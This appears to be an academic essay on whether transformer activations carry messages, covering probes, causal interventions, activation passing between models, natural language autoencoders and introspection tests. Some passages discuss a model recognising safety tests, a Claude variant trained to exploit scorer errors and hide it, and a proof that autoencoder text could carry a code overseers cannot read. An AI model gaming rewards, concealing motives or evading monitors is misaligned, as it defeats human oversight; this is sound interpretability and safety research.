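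Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the residual stream a "communication channel" because it does no processing itself and all the layers interact through it. They also wrote about its limited "bandwidth". A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier blocks together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has numbers to hold their results. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by subtracting what an earlier layer added, as a layer that added (0, −3, 0) would do in the example.

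The vocabulary of communication is now standard in research on transformers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that the parts of a transformer "communicate with each other by reading and writing to the residual stream". In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), heads and neurons "address one another", and a component that writes to the stream counts as connected to one that reads from it if their weights match far better than chance. The map shows which readers could respond to a writer, but not which ones do so on a particular sentence. *Talking Heads* studied one channel in more detail. In two models, this mechanism suppresses some of the items in a text by writing to a few dimensions of the stream that later layers read.

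### Trained on one loss

Training fits the parts of a language model to each other, which signalling requires. The weights start out random. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates the loss, which is high if the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Cao doubted that a single neuron could gain anything by acting on the world. An artificial neuron gains nothing, but the loss determines how its weights change, as payoffs determine how strategies change in a signalling game.

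A network with two weights shows how the fit arises. The input x is either 1 or −1, and the correct output is the same number. The sender writes a·x, and the receiver multiplies what it reads by b. If the loss is ½(1 − ab)², training changes the weights in these proportions:

change in a ∝ (1 − ab) · b

change in b ∝ (1 − ab) · a

If b is 0, the sender's value doesn't affect the receiver's output, and training leaves a unchanged. The receiver's response therefore helps explain what the sender transmits, and Godfrey-Smith uses this kind of feedback to distinguish signals from cues. Both weights rise to 1 if they start at 0.5 and fall to −1 if they start at −0.5, in which case the sender transmits −1 when the input is 1. Both arrangements work perfectly, like the two lantern codes.

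Elhage and colleagues point out that a full-sized model would also behave as before if someone rotated the whole residual stream, mixing all its numbers together, and rotated every matrix that interacts with it to match. A direction in the stream therefore has no meaning apart from the weights that write to it and read from it.

Lewis's players choose their rules separately, whereas one algorithm adjusts all the weights in a network. A critic could say this makes the layers more like gears that one machinist cut to fit together than like two people with a code. But an animal's cells don't have separate interests to reconcile either, and a signal requires only that the two sides work together because of their history. It is harder to say whether that history also gives the signal content.

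Engineers choose how many numbers the stream has, but training determines the code, including what any direction in the stream stands for. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?* (2019), a commentary on Brette's article, calls the coding metaphor an insufficient guide for building an AI that learns to achieve goals in a complex, changing environment. An engineer who knows that layers will need a code still has to find a task and a training method that produce a useful one.

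### Whether an activation can be wrong

On Shea's account, learning can give internal states functions. Training could then give a network's activations functions too, along with contents that are sometimes false. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies this idea to systems that learn from feedback and develop stable patterns of success and failure. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière add that the function must involve the world, and hold that states have correctness conditions because the system has acquired such a function.

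*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a language model's internal states should be judged by the training data, not by truth. Suppose most training texts that mention the Great Wall of China say it is visible from the Moon. An activation that leads the model to repeat this claim does what training shaped it to do, even though the claim is false.

This is a good argument against contents about the Great Wall, but it doesn't rule out contents about the text. Whether the subject of a sentence is singular is a fact about the sentence, and a model that gets it wrong will usually predict the next verb badly. Later stages of training may also give models contents about the world. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding reports in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that Coelho Mollo and Millière think the methods used to tune models after initial training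 encourage them to perform tasks that involve the world. If trainers reward true answers, the standard for a model's answers moves closer to truth, but only as far as the trainers can tell which answers are true.

The problem of saying exactly what the frog's neural activity means also arises for artificial networks. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which extends function-based theories of content to AI, discusses it. An activation might mean "the subject is singular" or "make the next verb singular". In most training sentences, the subject and the next verb are either both singular or both plural, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

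Function-based theories also make content depend on history. Philosophers illustrate this with Swampman, an imaginary being who forms by chance and is physically identical to an ordinary person. Classical teleosemantics implies that his internal states have no content, because he has no past. Similarly, if a program picked weights at random and happened to match a trained model, every experiment on the two networks would give the same results, but only the trained one would have states with functions. A researcher using such a theory therefore needs evidence about training as well as about the finished network. Unlike a biologist studying the evolution of a neuron, she can save the weights at every stage and study how the network's states developed.

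### What a probe can find

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. It does the same job as a decoder in neuroscience. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, but this condition is easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, under the mild assumption that every sentence produces different activations. Processing can't add information about the sentence, and under this assumption it loses none. An ideal probe could therefore find anything that a linguist could work out from the sentence.

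A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this could happen. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random. These random tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones is its selectivity.

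| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (a weighted sum for each tag) | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate, but the small network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to which layer represents parts of speech better, because a linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4).

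*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random tags are a fair control. An activation that identifies a word also determines its random tag, so a high score on the control task may be partly due to information in the activation, not just to the probe. Researchers still find such controls useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying worked more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could have scored well using only information about an activation's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

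Even a perfectly selective probe can find information that the network never uses. Control tasks help researchers judge whether a probe's accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe itself, but they don't show whether any later layer responds to what the probe found. In the earlier example, a probe could recover the 3 from the stream even if every later layer gave that number a weight of zero. To find out whether the network uses the number, researchers have to change it and see whether later layers respond.

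### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, and a way to test each of them:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property. Researchers can test this by training a probe.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform its task. If researchers remove the information and leave everything else alone, performance should get worse in the way they would expect.
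3. Misrepresentation: an activation can be wrong about the property. If researchers correct it, performance should improve in the way they would expect.

One of her examples uses BERT, a language model that fills in blanks. Given "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT should assign "waves" a higher probability than "wave", because the subject is "man", not "children". Suppose one number, s, in an activation carries the information that the subject is singular, and a probe calculates the probability of "singular" as 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

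| Intervention | s | Probe's probability of "singular" | What BERT should do if it uses s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 99% | Strongly prefer "waves" |
| Erase the information | 0 | 50% | Find "waves" and "wave" about equally likely |
| Reverse it | −4.6 | 1% | Strongly prefer "wave" |

Erasing the information raises the entropy of the probe's answer from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. If BERT then switched from "waves" to "waved", its performance might suffer, but the intervention would have disturbed the verb's tense, when the expected change was in its number.

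Now suppose that s is −2 for another sentence with a singular subject, perhaps because a plural noun comes just before the verb. The probe gives "singular" a probability of only 12%, and BERT predicts a plural verb. If researchers make s positive and BERT then predicts the singular verb, the third condition holds, and the original activation misrepresented the subject as plural.

In practice, s would not be a single separate number, so an intervention on it might also garble the information about which noun is the subject. That could spoil BERT's answer whether or not BERT uses s. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same results after the intervention as before it. She also wants the intervention to work for every plausible probe of the property being tested, because nobody knows which probe most resembles what the later layers do. But researchers can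 check only the properties they think of, as with the colour of the apples in the example from Pohl and colleagues.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like the first two but rejects the third. A mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a narrow task, so its accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure. That may be a reason to leave error out of the definition of representation, but a report must be able to be false.

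Under Harding's test, an activation can count as false only relative to a task that the researcher specifies. If the task were to predict what hurried people type, an activation that led to "the man with the children wave" might sometimes be the right one. The test also doesn't rule out the pressure in a brake line, since a mechanic who corrects it improves the braking. A researcher who wants to claim more for an activation than for brake fluid needs other grounds, such as the training that gave the activation its role.

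### How far interventions settle content

More ambitious experiments test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it should if the network uses that algorithm. To do this, they need to specify which part of the activations corresponds to each step of the algorithm.

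Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under reasonable assumptions any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They also mapped language models with random weights onto an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. The maps scored perfectly, even though the untrained models could not do the task. This can happen if every input produces a different activation, because a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activation, compute the answer itself and output an activation that produces that answer.

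This is the same problem that powerful probes have, and these experiments were supposed to solve it. Limiting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem, but networks may not store all their information linearly. The team also found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. This suggests a partial remedy, which is to treat a simple map as better evidence about the network than a complicated one.

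An intervention can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the information being tested. Damaging almost any part of a model that helps it write fluently will change what it writes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test for the claim that a model's explanation of its answer draws on a particular cue. Researchers replace the activations for that cue with those for a different cue. To pass the test, the explanation must shift towards the new cue by more than it does after a matched change that carries no information about which cue was present.

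*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce it and change it with stable effects, even if they cannot satisfactorily describe what it means. The difficulty with the frog was that too many descriptions fitted, but a network might have a state that plays a clear role in its predictions and that no human phrase fits.

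### Full access and exact repeats

Researchers can control experiments on artificial networks more tightly than experiments on brains. Electrodes reach a small fraction of an animal's neurons, and neuroscientists have to average over many trials, during which the animal learns and gets tired. In an artificial network, a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same activations and the same output, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains. A researcher can run a network twice on the same sentence, change one number the second time, and attribute the whole difference to that change. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but researchers can repeat the random choices too. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) report that repeated runs with identical settings reproduced the output exactly.

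When physiologists calculate an information rate, they subtract the neural noise. A network's activations have no such noise. A physiologist who finds a high rate has learned that the cell is reliable, but a high rate is less impressive in a network, because activations without noise are always reliable.

Full access to a network doesn't reveal content either. Harding notes that researchers can give a complete low-level description of what a network computes, but that this description reveals very little about how the network handles properties such as grammatical number. Better recordings would help neuroscientists find out what the rightward cell's spikes affect, but the experience with networks suggests that they would still disagree about what the spikes represent.

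### Activations passed between models

"Message" comes closest to being literal when one model passes its activations to another. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes them in terms of a sender, which exposes some of its internal numbers, and a receiver, which puts those numbers into its own computation without any text in between. The numbers are often the sender's cache, the stored results that its attention heads use to retrieve information from earlier tokens. One motive for bypassing text is that a model that writes down a word discards what its activations contained about the alternatives. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rotate the sender's final activations to fit the receiver's input, and report the best or equal-best score on 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

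A receiver's score can improve even when the receiver does not use the content of the sender's message. Zhang and Emu distinguish "positive signaling", in which the message depends on the sender's state, from "positive listening", in which the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. They also replaced messages with ones the sender had produced for other questions. On 60 competition mathematics problems, messages raised one model's accuracy by 15 points, but 8.33 of those points remained when the messages came from other problems, so only 6.67 points depended on the content.

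Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, compared questions that the receiver could answer alone with questions that it couldn't. On a medical test of the first kind, blanking out the sender's cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but substituting a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. For the second kind, the sender saw four pairs of made-up words and the receiver saw only a question about them, which it needed the right cache to answer.

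Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, used models that write by repeatedly revising a draft. In one task, each of two models had one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. In another, only the first model had information about which of ten codes was needed, and only the second had the table of codes.

| Task | Right message | No useful message | Message from another example |
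|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word pairs (Cheng and colleagues) | 100% | 24% | 11% |
| Science questions (Gazzaev and colleagues) | 80.8% | 72.6% | 46.8% |
| Table of codes (Gazzaev and colleagues) | 100% | 9.8% | 0% |

In all three tasks, the receiver did worse with a wrong message than with no useful message. Which example the message came from would not have mattered if the channel had helped only by giving the receiver more computation. The errors were also systematic, and with the word pairs, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched the example that the wrong cache came from. When Gazzaev and colleagues changed an entry in the table of codes, the receiver gave the new code every time. In that task the first message works like a request and the second like a report, although both are lists of numbers.

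In these systems, a clear boundary separates a sender from a receiver, and the sender has a fact that the receiver needs. The brain seems to lack both features. The receiver recovers the fact, so the activations meet the definition of a message, which doesn't require anyone to intend to communicate. The activations must still be in a form the receiver can use. Gazzaev and colleagues achieved this by training the channel for each task, with labels for what it should convey. In the system that Cheng and colleagues examined most closely, the sender and receiver were copies of one model, so the receiver could use the sender's cache as it had learned to use its own.

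Without such a fit, passing on activations may do little. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained networks to translate activations between models from different companies. For three pairs of models, the translation matched the right question out of 20 in 45 to 50% of cases. But when he inserted the translated activations into the receiving model, they steered its output towards the right question in only one pair, on 23.3% of 30 trials, compared with none when the activations came from a wrong question. He interprets even this as the transfer of a vehicle, not of meaning. The study is small, but the two pairs in which steering failed show again that researchers can find information in a state even when the receiver doesn't use that information.

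A message from the wrong example may still be true. The cache that misled the receiver correctly described the word pairs its own sender had been given. A clearer case of a false message would be one that misdescribed its own sender's pairs because the sender had processed them incorrectly. Researchers could recognise the error because they wrote the pairs and know which ones the message was supposed to describe.

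## Translating a model's activations into sentences

Researchers can also feed a model's activations to another model that describes them in English, and the description looks like a report. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026), which announced the best-known method, describes it as turning the "thoughts" of Claude, the company's language model, into text. The receiver here is a person who knows English, rather than a model that has learned to use the sender's numbers, as in the experiments on caches. It is unclear whether the words in the description have their usual meanings.

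### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. Both start as copies of the target, the model that researchers want to study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the two together:

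1. They run the target on a passage and save its activation, h, at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. They put h into the verbalizer's prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets about it.
3. The reconstructor reads only these snippets and computes its own version of the activation, ĥ.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. It also adjusts the verbalizer to make texts that led to a close match more likely.

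The error that training reduces is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² adds up the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. The researchers express the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always answered with the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Suppose the target model has only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.8) for the second, its squared error on each is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13, and the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.13/0.5 = 0.74. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. This fraction measures how close the reconstructed activations are to the originals, so a score of 0.74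 doesn't mean that 74% of the statements in the text are true.

The reconstruction error does not reward readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score went on rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries. To get these, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 many passages and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each one stopped. Training on the summaries alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting far from their style. The researchers also checked the verbalizer's texts for a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse on the altered texts, so most of the information it used did not depend on the exact wording.

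### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

A researcher who trains a probe must choose a property in advance, but an autoencoder can reveal something nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian came up in the verbalizer's texts long before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They then found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers.

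To find out whether the model uses what the text describes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text. They asked Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the old and new texts through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's original activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

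This shows that later layers respond to the difference between the two activations. But a push towards "mouse" might make a model write about mice whether or not it had planned a rhyme. In another experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and added the resulting difference, odd answers became much more common. The edit didn't replace "even" with "odd", so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. However, the preference for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

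Anthropic also uses the method to look for signs that a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic, the texts indicated such awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in less than 1% of real claude.ai conversations whose users had allowed training on their data. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the text for any one of them referred to a test. If the 50 texts were independent, a rate of 0.6% per text would flag 26% of transcripts. The rate is still far higher than in ordinary use, but it measures the share of transcripts with at least one such text, not how sure the model was or how much of the time it was aware of a test.

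Three checks supported the measurement. The texts mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than on real ones. They mentioned it more often when researchers pushed the model's activations towards a state associated with being tested, and less often when researchers pushed the activations the other way. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

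Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some state of the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. They argue that these checks don't show that the state is a belief about being tested, because a state that tracked artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would behave the same way. Some of the texts for SWE-bench problems mention the benchmark by name, which fits their alternative just as well. A model could recognise a benchmark problem without believing it is being tested, as a person can recognise an exam question in a book without believing they are being examined.

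### Statements about a white jacket

The texts also contain clearly false statements. In the experiment with the couplet, one text included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's output included a specific source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about details, and statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the rebuilt activations improved.

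The reconstructor helps only a little in finding the errors. When the researchers deleted true statements from a text, the reconstruction error rose more than when they deleted false ones, but the results for individual statements were noisy. Deleting a false statement related to the passage also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a statement is to the right topic, not to whether it is true.

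The verbalizer's text therefore has two receivers, the reconstructor and the human reader, with a different standard for each. A mistaken quotation about a white jacket could help the reconstructor if it suggests the right sort of playful verse, but it will mislead a person who reads it as a description of the prompt.

### Whose report it is

Suppose the verbalizer produces the sentence "this is a safety evaluation context" from the target model's activation at one token. That sentence could be a report by the target, by the verbalizer, or by the researcher who publishes it.

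The target model has the weakest claim to the sentence, because it didn't write the sentence and its later layers respond to the activation without receiving the English. The activation may itself be a report to those layers if training fitted them to use it in the right way, but the content of that report need not match the sentence. The sentence also doesn't supply the kind of inner reader that leads to a regress, since the target works the same way when nobody runs the verbalizer.

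The verbalizer is the sender in a fairly literal sense, because it and the reconstructor were trained to work together. The reconstructor succeeds when it can work out from the text which activation the verbalizer received. By the weaker standard for reports, the text is therefore a report about which activation that was. But it doesn't follow that the text is a report about what the target believes or what the activation does.

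Šekrst and Geld illustrate the gap with an invented description, in which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. The second part describes the activation's role, and a false account of that role could score just as well if the reconstructor produced nearly the same numbers from it. Šekrst and Geld compare the text to a witness's description that lets the police pick out a suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

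Researchers also differ about what makes a description faithful. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, judges each statement by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, but not by whether it describes the model's later computation. Šekrst and Geld require a description to give the role the state actually plays. The statement "this activation carries information about rabbits" could be faithful by Dingeto's standard even if no later layer used the information. An experiment like the one with the mouse would be needed to show that "the model is planning to rhyme with rabbit" meets Šekrst and Geld's standard. Šekrst and Geld suggest publishing statements about a state's role separately and marking them as hypotheses until someone tests them by intervention.

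The sentence "Claude believed it was being tested" is the researcher's report. She chose the layer and the tokens, decided what would count as awareness, and can give reasons for the claim or withdraw it. The verbalizer's text is part of her evidence, just as a decoder's output is part of a neuroscientist's evidence.

### What the translator already knows

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may add things from its own knowledge that the activation never contained. This risk is easiest to see in methods that answer questions, such as activation oracles. An activation oracle is a model that receives an activation and a question such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer, for instance because they gave the target model a hidden instruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles'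 scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about an answer concerning electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names. They trust unprompted text more because an oracle can guess from the question.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, much as an oracle does, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model's prompt without special training. On standard tests, such as naming a country's currency, a model given only the original words did as well as LIT or better on average, and much better than Patchscopes. So those tests can't show that either method reveals anything about the target model beyond its input.

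Li and colleagues then taught a target model facts about invented people, including their imaginary countries and favourite foods. Neither method recovered any of these facts when the translating model hadn't learned them too. After the researchers taught the translating model the same facts, the methods gave the right answer 15 to 47% of the time, depending on the question. When the activations came from a target that had never learned the facts, accuracy was still 12 to 50%. The translating model may have guessed some of these right answers, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but it could not have got them from the target.

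Li and colleagues' result bears on Anthropic's most impressive demonstration of natural language autoencoders, although they didn't test these autoencoders, which are trained differently. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Without seeing the training data, an automated investigator with an autoencoder discovered this motive in 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same altered model, so its weights already held the relevant knowledge. This hardly matters to an investigator, since the motive was real, but to support the claim that the text reports what one activation contains, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a verbalizer that started from an unaltered model.

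Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to limit fabrication by using two models. One recovers the source text from the activation, and the other, which they do not train, answers questions about the recovered text. This improved recovery of the gist by up to 17.1 percentage points over the best competing method, and recovery of details by up to 9.3 points. The recovered text is easy to check against the original, but the more closely it matches, the more it is a report about the input rather than about what the target model did with that input.

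### A code that the score cannot see

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, treats the method as a Lewis signalling game. During training, the verbalizer is the sender and the reconstructor is the receiver, but a human overseer replaces the reconstructor when the system is in use. Denamganaï proves that no score based on reconstructing the activations can guarantee that the overseer will understand the words.

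The proof is short. Let V be the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. Let σ be any rule that replaces each text with another and that someone can reverse, such as swapping "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Now change the verbalizer so that it applies σ to everything it writes, and change the reconstructor so that it first undoes σ. The rebuilt activation is

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

which is the same as before. Every score that depends on the rebuilt activation is therefore the same too, but a person who reads English would now think of a mouse when the old text mentioned a rabbit. The two systems are like the two lantern codes.

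The proof doesn't show that real autoencoders have such codes. The summaries at the start of training and the penalty on style both favour ordinary English, and Denamganaï allows that, among the systems training produces, higher scores may go with more understandable texts. But the texts also depend heavily on where training starts. He cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who trained one autoencoder from implausible descriptions and another in the usual way. The two autoencoders explained almost the same share of the variance (0.68 and 0.70), but a language model rated 0.7% of the first one's statements plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's.

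Denamganaï also tested public autoencoders for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on about 95 conversations each. For every conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts and then changed one or two claims in each to make false ones, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model, standing in for a human overseer, read the verbalizer's text and tried to pick out the true account. Because some false accounts sounded wrong by themselves, Denamganaï repeated the test with text from the wrong conversation and used that score as the baseline:

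gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With Qwen's texts the judge scored 0.615 against a baseline of 0.563, so the gain was 0.052/0.437, or 12%.

| What the judge read | Gain for Qwen | Gain for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 92 to 100% | 92 to 100% |
| The verbalizer's text | 12% | about 25% |
| An activation oracle's answer | Not tested | 19% |
| The logit lens (the 30 tokens that the activation most favours) | At most 7% | At most 7% |

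The same judge did much better on an easier task, in which the false accounts came from other conversations. With Qwen's texts it scored 0.857, where chance was about 0.5. The texts were therefore good enough to show which conversation an activation came from, but not which of two similar statements about it was true. One would expect this if training rewards a text for identifying an activation and never requires it to exclude a false description.

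A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't explain the poor results. Gemma's reconstructor, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, separated true from false accounts about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor did. For Gemma's texts, the reconstructor that had trained with them did better, but only when the true account kept its original wording. The comparison with the conversation somewhat favors the conversation, because a judge that had read the conversation had already removed the false accounts it couldn't reject. The oracle's result is also a weak test of oracles, because Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text."

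An overseer who can read the conversation doesn't need a translation to learn what is in it. Denamganaï therefore ran another test, on whether a hint caused the model's answer, which an overseer can't tell from the conversation. Suppose the model answers B to a multiple-choice question without a hint. If it answers D when the prompt mentions a professor who favours D, the hint changed the answer. If the professor favours B instead, the model answers B, as it would have without the hint. In both cases the overseer sees a hint followed by the matching answer.

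The activations contained information about whether the hint mattered. On questions where knowing the correct answer didn't help, a linear probe for Qwen ranked a case where the hint mattered above one where it didn't 84% of the time, with a margin of error from 67 to 96%. But none of the 465 texts for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no judge that read them gained more than 8%. Denamganaï looked at only one token in each prompt, so a text for another token might have mentioned the hint, and the larger Claude autoencoders might do better. Still, if an overseer had assumed that no hint influenced the model because these texts didn't mention one, they would have been wrong in every case where a hint had.

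When Anthropic announced the method in May 2026, it warned that the texts can be wrong. Its researchers read them for their themes and try to confirm their findings by other methods. The company had already used the autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, but it considered them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. A text can still help an audit by leading someone to the right conversation, even when many of its statements are false.

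### Asking the model itself

Researchers could avoid the translator by asking the target model about its own states. The answer would then be the target's in a clear sense, because the same model would produce both the activation and the sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the target might use the whole conversation to work out an answer it had not reached earlier, and that it might not answer honestly.

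The answer also may not depend on the internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input words, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models. Success on those tasks therefore doesn't require access to anything inside the model, just as answering the currency questions didn't require an activation.

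Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a better experiment in 2025. He told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds. On some trials he added a vector for a particular concept to the model's activations, then asked whether the model noticed anything. The models detected some of the injections and seldom reported one that hadn't happened. The prompt didn't reveal which trials had an injection, so the answers must have depended on the internal change.

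Singh and colleagues accept this but question what the answers are about. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my present state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers added a separate answer option for manipulation by the prompt, Llama still mostly chose injection, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

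The team couldn't test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, and they don't conclude that models can't introspect. Their result is also compatible with a model's answer being a true report about its state, after either an injection or a strange prompt, if the answer means only "something is unusual". The mistake would then be to read the answer as a report about what caused that state.

Singh and colleagues require more than a reliable answer for introspection in the strong sense. One of the model's states must represent another, which they compare to a computer program that can examine its own workings as well as run. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in an activation grew too large. Nobody would say that the rule was looking inward, but if engineers relied on it to detect tampering, its output would be a report by the weaker standard, and a false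 one when something harmless made the numbers grow.
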